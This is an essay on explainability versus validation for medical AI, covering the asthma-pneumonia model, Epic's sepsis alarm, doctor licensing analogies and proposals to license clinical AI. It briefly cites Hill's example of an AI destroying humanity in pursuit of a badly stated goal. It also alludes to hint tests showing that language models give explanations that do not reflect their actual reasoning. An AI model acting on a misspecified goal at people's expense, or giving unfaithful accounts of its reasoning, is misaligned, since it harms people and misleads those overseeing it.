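Accuracy may not be enough to make a system reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 photographs and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in science connects it with the curve of a mouth. In his newer account, reliability therefore also depends on whether a system has a sound scientific basis, and whether scientists and others accept it after debate and attempts to replicate its results.

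This makes the theory more plausible but brings it closer to the Explanation View, because experts can't judge a network's scientific basis without some idea of what it responds to. Durán doesn't say how to weigh one kind of evidence against another, so two hospital committees could apply his account to the same sepsis alarm and disagree. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts it as another sign of reliability if people and AI together do better than either alone. That test would be hard to pass, since on average the combination has done worse than the better of the two.

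### Hinton's surgeon

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to suppose that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The AI would cure 100 more patients in every 1,000, and it is hard to think of an explanation that would justify giving up those cures. Hinton also sees nothing unusual in an AI being unable to explain its decisions. A University of Toronto article cites his example of a written number, which both people and neural networks can read without being able to explain how.

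The surgeon example treats the cure rates as known, but a real patient would have to ask where they came from. If each surgeon had treated only 50 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 4 points in the human's favour to 24 points in the AI's. With 500 patients each, it would run from about 6 to 14 points in the AI's favour.

Even large numbers would mislead her if the two surgeons had treated different kinds of patients. In the invented figures below, the human surgeon does better with both early and late cancers but has a lower overall success rate because half of his patients had late cancer.

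| Patients cured | Early cancer | Late cancer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 855 of 900 (95%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Human surgeon | 490 of 500 (98%) | 310 of 500 (62%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

A trial that assigned patients to surgeons at random would solve this problem. Hinton's example also depends on the rates holding at the patient's own hospital, and on her having no third option, such as a human surgeon advised by the AI. If all this is true, a ban would be very hard to defend. But patients and hospitals usually lack the evidence that the example starts with.

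### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

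Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the data did die less often than average. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added risk. A hospital that used the prediction of low risk to send these patients home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, retold the story with colleagues in 2015. Nobody could read the network's parameters, but the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern from the same data. They decided against using it on patients, partly because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed. Caruana argues from this case that experts should be able to read a model. His team's 2015 model displayed the effect of each factor separately, so a doctor could find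 the asthma effect and correct it. On the pneumonia data, it was about as accurate as a random forest.

London thinks instead that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care.

| | Risk of death with usual care | Risk of death if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with asthma | 5% | 25% |
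| Pneumonia without asthma | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on hospital records estimates *P*(death | patient's condition, usual care). To decide who can safely go home, a hospital needs *P*(death | patient's condition, sent home). London adds that asthma is only the most obvious example of this problem, because every outcome in the records depends partly on the treatment the patient received. Correcting the estimate for asthma would leave the same problem in the estimates for other conditions. He proposes working out which decisions the data can support, testing the system on those and preventing its use for anything else.

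London is right about the cause of the problem, but his remedy works only if somebody notices that the two columns differ. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the difference, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial that let the model decide whom to admit might have revealed it by causing deaths, whereas the readable rules exposed the danger before anyone was hurt.

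A defender of validation could reply that a careful reviewer would have asked how treatment had affected the records, even without seeing any rules. Doctors also recognised the asthma rule as dangerous only because they already knew about asthma, and they might have accepted an equally dangerous rule about a condition they understood less well. Like the source tags on the horse pictures, the case supports letting experts read models during development more than it supports requiring an explanation for every patient.

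### When conditions change

Epic's sepsis alarm shows that a system can perform much worse outside its developer's tests. Epic had reported that its model ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model, it did so 63 per cent of the time.

The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Just 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

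In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, showed that the model's apparent accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. When they counted predictions from every stage of a hospital stay, it ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model's predictions seemed to reflect what doctors already suspected, as a doctor at Duke had guessed about Sepsis Watch. One of the Epic model's original inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so a list of its inputs would have been a useful warning.

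Equipment can make a difference too. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues reported in 2023 that a commercial AI system, tested on mammograms from a British screening programme, would have recalled 48 per cent of the women for further tests at the threshold set in advance. The programme actually recalled 5 per cent. Adjusting the threshold for the site reduced the system's figure to 13 per cent. They also found that a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the system's recall rate, although the AI had not changed.

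Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a similar problem from Thailand. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital left it unable to grade many of the images. According to Durán, only a fraction of the cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended in South Korea and Denmark matched those recommended by local doctors. Disagreement alone doesn't show which side was wrong, but it does show that success in one country was poor evidence of how the system would perform in another.

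These cases weaken the comparison with aspirin, which is the same substance in every hospital. Defenders of the Validation View can answer that testing exposed most of these failures without anyone having to explain an output. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors can check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data, as they would with a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity but not for a software upgrade that the doctor doesn't know about. Given these cases, the Validation View is defensible only if "validated" means recently tested for a particular use, with the hospital's own patients and equipment.

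### Reasons for the patient

Holm accepts that a good test record may be enough for some medical decisions, but he objects to relying on it alone for decisions that doctors and patients should make together. In an example he takes from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, a woman with breast cancer must decide whether to have a double mastectomy that an opaque system ranked first, and her doctor can't tell her why it did. Holm adds that such decisions depend on the patient's values. A treatment might prevent her from doing something that matters greatly to her, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure how much weight that deserves.

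Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable result doesn't tell anyone what to do. If a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. But Durán and Jongsma think the problem in cases like the double mastectomy is a lack of choice, not opacity. In their view, the system should rank several suitable treatments, and the doctor should explain the risks and implications of each, which doesn't require explaining the algorithm. Blackman and Veerapen point out that patients regularly consent to treatment for illnesses whose cause nobody knows.

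These replies cover most of what the woman needs. The history of the radical mastectomy also shows the danger of giving reasons too much weight, because thousands of women were given a clear reason for the operation and it was false. But a list of options doesn't help if she asks why the system puts a double mastectomy first for her. Perhaps it does so because her records show a gene variant that makes cancer in the other breast more likely. Only an explanation of this output would tell her that, and she would want to repeat the genetic test before agreeing. Or perhaps the system ranks treatments purely by survival, and the difference is half a percentage point. In that case, the developers could tell her what they designed the system to maximise without explaining any output.

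Blackman and Veerapen doubt that the doctor needs an explanation either. They argue that if she has other knowledge about the case, she can explain her own decision, and if she has none, she couldn't assess the system's reasons anyway. They overlook the doctor who wants to combine her knowledge with the system's output. If a risk score already reflects the patient's age and she adjusts for age herself, she counts it twice. A list of the system's inputs would help her avoid this, but she might need an explanation to know how much age affected the score.

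### Accurate systems that doctors ignore

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London too readily assumes that accurate diagnoses improve patients' health. A correct diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it, and people sometimes reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, and it is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate system could be better for patients if doctors understood it and therefore used it.

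Suppose doctors are right in 80 per cent of cases on their own, a black box is right in 92 per cent and an interpretable model in 88 per cent. Suppose also that doctors follow the black box in a random 40 per cent of cases and the interpretable model in a random 90 per cent, and otherwise use their own judgement. They will be right 84.8 per cent of the time with the black box (0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 80) and 87.2 per cent with the interpretable model. They would do better with the black box only if they followed it in more than 60 per cent of cases.

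The numbers are invented, but a defender of validation can accept the point behind them. London asks for trials that measure patient outcomes, which would include the effect of ignored advice. If such a trial favoured the interpretable model, the hospital should use it. The defender can add that getting people to follow a model's advice more often isn't always an improvement, because explanations have often made people follow wrong advice as well as right advice.

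In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues could fairly say there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients, but there is more now. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Results published in 2025 show that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group. Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how well its risk scores would have worked alone.

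Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's view that interpretable models often match black boxes. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable algorithms are a subset *E* of all the algorithms *A* that could do a task, so the best of them cannot beat the best overall:

max over *E* of performance ≤ max over *A* of performance

This is true but matters little in practice. Nobody knows the best possible algorithm for detecting sepsis, and a hospital chooses among the few that developers have built. The best of those may well be interpretable, especially if being able to read the model helped its developers correct it.

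### Explanation alongside testing

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They want every medical AI system to be thoroughly evaluated, and treat whether it also needs explanations as a separate question. A program that speeds up image reconstruction may not need them, but a doctor who has to evaluate a predicted risk of complications may need to know the reasons behind it.

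Cinà and colleagues also consider drugs a poor comparison for AI. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the user has to control the ways the machine can fail. They think AI needs similar oversight, since it can spread quickly, disadvantage some groups of patients and become less reliable when its input data change. Doctors could provide some of this oversight. If an explanation shows that a model gives weight to a patient's glucose level, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense, although a highlighted patch of an image is much harder to interpret. Trials are also slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on anyone.

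A defender of validation can accept this last suggestion, because the Validation View is about what justifies using the finished system. The argument about oversight is harder to answer. If an AI system misses a tumour, the hospital may not find out for a year or more, and the system's accuracy figures may look normal in the meantime. But the hospital can also monitor the system's inputs and the share of patients it flags, without this delay. The effect of the upgrade to the British mammography machines appeared in the recall rate. Explanations might not have revealed it, because the area highlighted on each woman's scan could have looked plausible.

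The two sides still disagree about cases in which getting an explanation means losing some accuracy, though less than it first appears. Cinà and colleagues would decide each case separately, and London objects only to a general preference for simpler models. But London expects anyone who chooses the less accurate system to show that patients benefit, whereas Cinà and colleagues think the particular risks of AI already justify closer oversight than other treatments receive. London's demand is reasonable for a hospital that has recently tested both systems on its own patients, but a hospital that has only the developer's figures doesn't know how much accuracy it would be giving up.

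## Why doctors are trusted, and how far the comparison holds

A hospital checks a doctor's degree, training, licence and references before hiring her, but it usually has no figure for how accurate her diagnoses are. It then lets her diagnose patients who couldn't judge her reasoning even if she explained it in full. If this is reasonable, an AI system might be able to earn trust in the same way.

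### The comparison and its two uses

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Patients can't inspect a doctor's reasoning, and most couldn't assess it if they did.
2. They still have good grounds for trusting her, because she has trained, passed examinations and obtained a licence, and because other people oversee her work.
3. An AI system could have equivalent backing.
4. Patients would then have good grounds for trusting the system without inspecting its reasoning.

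Defenders of the Validation View can use this to argue against any general requirement that AI systems explain their decisions. Others use it to support such a requirement temporarily, saying that a system should have to provide reasons until it has something like a medical qualification. The two positions are compatible.

The second use also has to assume that reasons are an acceptable substitute for missing qualifications. They are not in medicine, where a hospital would not let an unlicensed person operate, however well that person could explain appendicitis.

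The training of junior doctors is the closest thing medicine has to this arrangement. A trainee tells a senior colleague what she thinks is wrong with the patient and why. The colleague, who can also examine the patient, then agrees or corrects her. Her explanation is useful because it goes to someone who can check it. The comparison therefore supports requiring an uncertified system to give its reasons to a doctor who also assesses the patient, but not letting the system advise patients directly as long as it explains itself.

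### Why a consent form is enough

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses medicine to make a point about website privacy notices. She considers why patients sign a consent form before a delicate operation, even though the form can't give them enough information to judge the surgery. They sign because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its long apprenticeships, certificates, peer oversight and professional codes, and "the system's interest (whatever the source) in our well-being".

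Theunissen and Browning (2022) apply this to medical AI in *Putting explainable AI in context*. A consent form would not make patients trust medicine if they didn't already. Similarly, they argue, an accuracy score or a heat map helps a doctor only if she already has reason to trust the people who designed and installed the system.

This seems right about a developer's own figures, as hospitals discovered when they relied on Epic's figures for its sepsis alarm. But it is too strong as a general claim, because a hospital that tests a system on its own patients gets evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer.

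Nissenbaum's point is also about why people do trust medicine, which is different from whether they should. In surveys by Roy Perlis and colleagues, the share of American adults who had a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. Doctors' training and examinations changed very little in that time.

Medicine's safeguards can also miss problems. Theunissen and Browning discuss the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood. Its makers had tested the technology mainly on white people. A study published in 2020, after hospitals had used the device for decades, found that it often overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, making them seem less ill than they were.

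### Institutional explanations for medical AI

Theunissen and Browning propose that doctors receive an "institutional explanation" of a system, which gives reasons for relying on it in a particular setting and not for a single output. It would cover matters such as:

- what the designers wanted the system to do, and how clinicians took part in designing it
- which patients the training data came from, and for whom the system is less reliable
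- how the designers measured accuracy, including in real use
- what value judgements they made, for example in deciding how high a risk should trigger treatment
- when someone will next audit the system

A doctor using a program that detects skin cancer might learn that it was trained mostly on photographs of light skin and is probably less reliable on darker skin. Theunissen and Browning point out that a dermatologist would defend her own reliability with similar facts. She would say that she learned from pictures under a supervisor, is most comfortable with certain conditions on certain types of skin, and is usually right.

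They also reconsider the pneumonia model, which gave patients with asthma low risk scores. They think a list of the most influential features would have put asthma near the top and left the doctors as puzzled as before, because intensive treatment appears in the records as many small entries rather than as one feature. From an institutional explanation, the doctors could have learned what care each prediction assumed. This is a good criticism of feature lists, but not of the readable rules that exposed the problem.

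An institutional explanation can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a tool from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, doctors knew much more about the disease, and both the virus and the people catching it had changed, so the original reasons no longer justified using the tool without a new test.

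One case they describe shows the value and limits of institutional explanation. After chemotherapy had removed a woman's cancer, her doctors told her that an AI system predicted another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and they pressed her to accept it. But they couldn't say how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it handled best, when anyone had last evaluated it or what factors the prediction depended on. An institutional explanation would have answered the first three questions. She would have needed an explanation of the output to learn which factors mattered in her own case.

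Theunissen and Browning do not test whether doctors given such explanations rely on systems more wisely. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a doctor's certificate comes from a board that doesn't employ her, whereas a developer would write much of the institutional explanation itself. Unless somebody independent checks that explanation, it doesn't give the assurance that a certificate does.

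### Whether examinations predict good care

The comparison assumes that a doctor's qualifications are evidence of how well she will treat patients. Researchers have tested this by linking doctors' examination scores to deaths among their patients.

The strongest recent study is by Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared doctors who scored in the top quarter on the board certification examination with those in the bottom quarter.

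| Outcome | Overall rate | Difference, top quarter against bottom quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | −8.0% | −13.0% to −3.1% |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | −3.5% | −6.7% to −0.4% |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | −9.3% | −13.0% to −5.7% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No significant difference | |

These are relative differences. An 8 per cent reduction in a death rate of 3.5 per cent is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The 30-day figures also work out to about three fewer per 1,000, so the gap appeared early and did not grow.

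Gray and colleagues also found that "milestone" ratings, which training programmes give to junior doctors as they progress, did not predict any of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a 7-day death rate 2.7 per cent higher than patients of doctors with low ones, with a confidence interval from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher.

John Norcini and colleagues found a similar pattern with American medical licensing examinations. In 2014 they reported that patients of foreign-trained doctors with lower scores were more likely to die, even though the doctors had taken the examination about a decade earlier. In 2024 they analysed 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania, this time including doctors trained in the United States. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average doctor and one who outscores five in six colleagues, was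 associated with 5.51 per cent lower odds of death in hospital.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Among 150,907 patients, the odds of death were 6 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's USMLE score (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 11 per cent), or about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for about 12 per cent.

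In the same study, patients of board-certified doctors were somewhat less likely to die than patients of uncertified ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17 per cent lower odds of death than patients of American-trained ones, after adjustment for examination scores. That difference is larger than the one associated with a standard deviation of score, so the examination may not measure something important about doctors, or the two groups may have treated different kinds of patients.

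These studies did not randomly assign patients to doctors. Gray and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing doctors within the same hospital and adjusting for patients' characteristics, but high scorers may also have trained in better programmes. According to Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024), some of the researchers, including Gray, work for the board that sets the certification examination. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the licensing examinations, took part in both of the newer Pennsylvania analyses.

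The doctors in the bottom quarter had also passed, so the studies show that scores matter above the pass mark but can't show how patients would fare with people who failed. Abulela and colleagues think that leaving those people out probably makes the association look weaker than it is. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results in two postgraduate examinations to later disciplinary action.

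The premise holds, but an examination score is weak evidence of how good any one doctor is. Some medical AI already has more direct evidence, such as the Swedish breast-screening trial, and hardly any individual doctor has been tested that way.

### What doctors have to disclose

Doctors also have to explain themselves more than the comparison suggests. In the American case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon operated on a young man's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1 per cent, and the patient was partly paralysed afterwards. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if other doctors don't usually mention them. By 2016, nearly half of American states judged disclosure from the patient's point of view.

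The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). According to Gollop, Morrison and colleagues (2015), Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor thought the risk of serious injury was small and did not tell her about the danger or the option of a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

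The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. MDDUS's *A reasonable patient*, an article from a body that defends doctors, quotes the judgment's statement that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages".

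Neither case requires a doctor to explain how she reached her judgement. A surgeon can say that one patient in 100 loses some movement and that physiotherapy is an alternative, without describing how she read the scan. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court left even the question of which alternatives are reasonable largely to doctors' professional judgement.

If the same duty applied to AI, a patient could expect to hear how often the system is wrong for people like her, what happens when it is, and what her alternatives are. Most of this information comes from validation. But an accuracy figure alone would not be enough, because Montgomery's doctor had a percentage in mind and still misjudged what it would mean to her patient.

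Doctors do have to give their reasons to other professionals. They record them in the notes, present difficult cases to colleagues and defend them in court. Under the House of Lords' 1997 decision in *Bolitho*, a doctor accused of negligence can't rely on expert support that doesn't withstand logical analysis. So the first premise of the comparison is true of most patients but not of the institutions that oversee doctors. Trust in doctors is reasonable partly because somebody competent can demand an explanation when things go wrong. For trust in an AI system to have equivalent backing, investigators would have to be able to get a comparable explanation from the system.

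### How well people know their own reasons

People can be mistaken about their own reasons, even when they are sincere. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost all of them denied it.

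In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of these swaps and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

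Both experiments resemble the hint tests on language models, and they show that a confident, sensible explanation of a decision is weak evidence of what caused it. But they involved trivial choices by people with no special training, so they don't show how often doctors are wrong about their reasons for a diagnosis.

Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on why people worry more about unexplained algorithms than about judges, recruiters and doctors, who don't have to explain every decision either. The researchers argue that people mistakenly think they understand how other humans decide. People seem to assume that a judge's mind works like their own, but they assume this less readily about a computer.

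### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue from evidence of this kind that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. In 2018, a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Judges and loan officers give reasons, but these don't reveal the mental processes behind their decisions, and nobody expects them to.

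Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour through its physics, through its design, and through its beliefs and aims. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a good explanation is that she is saving for a house. A record of her brain activity would be longer and less useful. They think explanations of AI should also be at the level of beliefs and aims. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had driven less at night.

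This argument supports the Validation View less than its name suggests. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, and object only to demands for a system's inner workings. They also distinguish *accreditation*, a check that a decision-maker has the right qualifications, from *performance-based auditing*, a continuing check that it does the work properly. They consider accreditation the lower standard. They want both checks for sensitive decisions such as medical screening and parole, whether a person or a machine makes them, so by their standard many doctors are also checked too little.

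Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as AI, but denies that the two therefore deserve the same treatment. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden workings are fairly stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them with different methods, data and goals. Hill's examples of possible harms range from new, better-hidden forms of discrimination to an AI destroying humanity in pursuit of a badly stated goal. Hill adds that if some humans were as varied and changeable as AI, people shouldn't entrust decisions to them either, so the standard is the same for both.

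Hill convincingly explains why a doctor's opacity is easier to accept than a network's. A colleague knows roughly how a tired or overconfident doctor goes wrong, but she wouldn't have guessed that a network was relying on the lettering on an X-ray. It is less clear that explanations are necessary, since tests could also reveal unfamiliar errors if someone thought to include the right cases.

Another reason to ask more of AI than of doctors, even if it is no more dangerous, is that engineers can inspect and redesign a program in ways that nobody can inspect and redesign a brain. If a developer could easily find out why its system fails, it should do so, even though doctors can't do the same for their own errors.

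### Whether one ability is evidence of another

A written examination covers a small part of a doctor's work, and its questions are not a random sample of the whole. Her score is therefore a fair estimate of her performance only if the skills it tests usually come with the ones it doesn't. An examiner who passes her assumes, for example, that someone who can answer written questions about sepsis can also notice that a patient is confused or that a chart belongs to someone else. This assumption is usually safe with people, but a language model could do better than most doctors on the questions and still make a mistake that no medical student would make.

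People who are strong in one ability aren't always strong in another either. In family medicine, the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that licensing scores predicted later examination results but not milestone ratings. A study at one American children's hospital, *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted*, reached the same conclusion about its trainees' ratings. The evidence is mixed, though. *Additional tools to boost internal medicine residents’ evaluations* (Abdel-Aziz, Barnett and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study in which milestone ratings and board scores did correlate.

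Supervisors' ratings may measure something that examinations miss. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that doctors whose supervisors had rated them highly for professionalism and communication got better patient reviews in their first year of working alone. Medicine makes up for the limits of examinations by using several kinds of assessment, including years of supervised work in which a senior doctor can notice a weakness that no examination covers.

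A defender of the comparison can reply that developers don't need to assume anything about how a system's abilities go together, because they can test each task separately and limit the system to those it has passed, as London recommends. This works for a sepsis alarm, which has one task. But nobody can list all the tasks of a chatbot that will answer any medical question, so the people approving it would have to assume, as examiners do with doctors, that its abilities go together, and they would have much less reason to believe it.

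### Liability and professional duties

A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can be sued, and a licensing board can stop her from practising. She also has duties to the patient, such as admitting when a problem is beyond her competence. A program has no such duties and can't be penalised in these ways.

Zerilli and colleagues don't think this justifies a higher standard of transparency for AI. Societies punish careless professionals because people have motives that can lead them astray. A program has no such motives, so in their view sanctions only bring people up to the standard that machines start from.

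This is a fair point about the program, but the company that sells it may be tempted to release it early or publish only its best results. Liability also pays for the injured patient's care, which she needs even if the threat of a lawsuit would not have changed anyone's behaviour. The law can put these responsibilities on companies. New European rules on defective products, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software and don't require the injured person to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective.

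The comparison with doctors is weaker when several people share responsibility. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system, the developer can say she should have checked it, and she can say she had no way to. An explanation of the recommendation could then help a court decide who was at fault, even if it would not have helped the doctor avoid the mistake.

### The same error in every hospital

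Suppose a doctor has a 1 per cent chance of holding a certain dangerous misconception, and an AI model has the same chance of having an equivalent fault. If 1,000 hospitals each employ a different doctor, about ten will have the problem. If they all use the same model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will have it and a 1 per cent chance that all will. The average is ten hospitals in both cases, but the worst outcome is far worse with the model.

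Second opinions also lose much of their value when both come from the same model. If two doctors are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, they are both wrong in only 1 per cent. But if a model misreads a scan, a second hospital that uses the same model on that scan will usually get the same wrong answer.

Doctors' errors are not independent either, because doctors learn from the same teachers and textbooks. The radical mastectomy was one mistake repeated in hospitals around the world for decades. Shared faults in software can also be easier to find and correct. A doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year would meet a problem that affects one in 10,000 about once every five years, and would probably put it down to bad luck. A model used on ten million patients a year would produce 1,000 such cases, enough to reveal a pattern if hospitals pooled their reports. The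 developer could then correct every copy at once, whereas surgeons took many years to give up the radical mastectomy.

Zerilli and colleagues answer the point about scale differently. They say that a supreme court's rulings or a head of government's decisions also affect millions of people, and that higher stakes call for more transparency from people and machines alike. By this reasoning, though, a model used in 1,000 hospitals should meet a higher standard than any doctor in one of them, which is what many critics of black boxes wanted.

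### New versions and repeated tests

A doctor who passed her examinations last year is much the same doctor today, but an AI developer can change a model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A certificate for the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

Zerilli and colleagues compare required software updates to the courses that doctors must take to keep their knowledge current. The comparison is limited because an update can change how software performs unrelated tasks, while a weekend course on heart failure won't change how a doctor treats broken bones. A better reply to concerns about updates is that a hospital can keep the old version until the new one has passed the same tests, although the supplier of an online service may withdraw the old version.

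Software's clearest advantage over people is that it can be tested more extensively. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer 80 per cent of a 240-question examination correctly. The 95 per cent margin of error for each score is about 5 percentage points either way. The program could answer 10,000 questions in an afternoon, which would reduce its margin to less than one point, and it could do so again after every update. This advantage is limited because somebody has to find 10,000 cases with known answers that resemble future patients. If developers reuse the same cases for each version, they may end up tuning the system to the test.

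Testers can also give a program the same patient twice, changing only one detail, such as her race, her age or the order in which she mentions her symptoms. If the recommendation changes when it shouldn't, they have found a fault without needing an explanation of the program's reasoning. A doctor would notice the repetition and try to be consistent, so researchers studying whether race affects doctors' decisions usually give different versions of a case to different doctors. This shows whether doctors are biased on average, but not whether a particular doctor is.

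## Proposals to examine and license AI as clinicians are

Some researchers and regulators want to approve medical chatbots the way medicine approves doctors, because nobody can list every task such a chatbot might perform. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue for licensing. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Generative models strain that system because they can respond to almost any request, across many areas of medicine.

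### From examination to discipline

Under this scheme, an AI system would go through much the same stages as a doctor. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels.

| Stage | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Medical degree and national board examinations | Tests of each competence the licence will cover |
| Supervised practice | Residency | A pilot in nationally accredited health systems |
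| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of independence |
| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital's AI committee grants privileges and can switch the system off |
| Re-testing | Continuing education and periodic assessments | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance |
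| Discipline | A board can fine, suspend or retrain the doctor | A board can impose probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence |

The developer of a hypothetical program that adjusts blood pressure drugs would first show that the program is accurate about the drugs, their interactions and the warning signs of an overdose. Doctors at an accredited hospital would then supervise its use with real patients. The licence might cover adults without kidney disease and require a doctor to approve each change of dose. Another hospital could set stricter limits than the licence, such as excluding patients over 80 until it had results for them. If too many patients began to faint, that hospital could switch the program off, and the licensing board could order a correction and record it in a public database.

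Liability would depend on how independently the system works. If it has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for mistakes. The developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy, for example in lower-risk tasks. This arrangement is sensible for unsupervised systems but hard on supervisors, because clinicians often fail to notice when AI advice is wrong. It also gives the developer a financial reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge.

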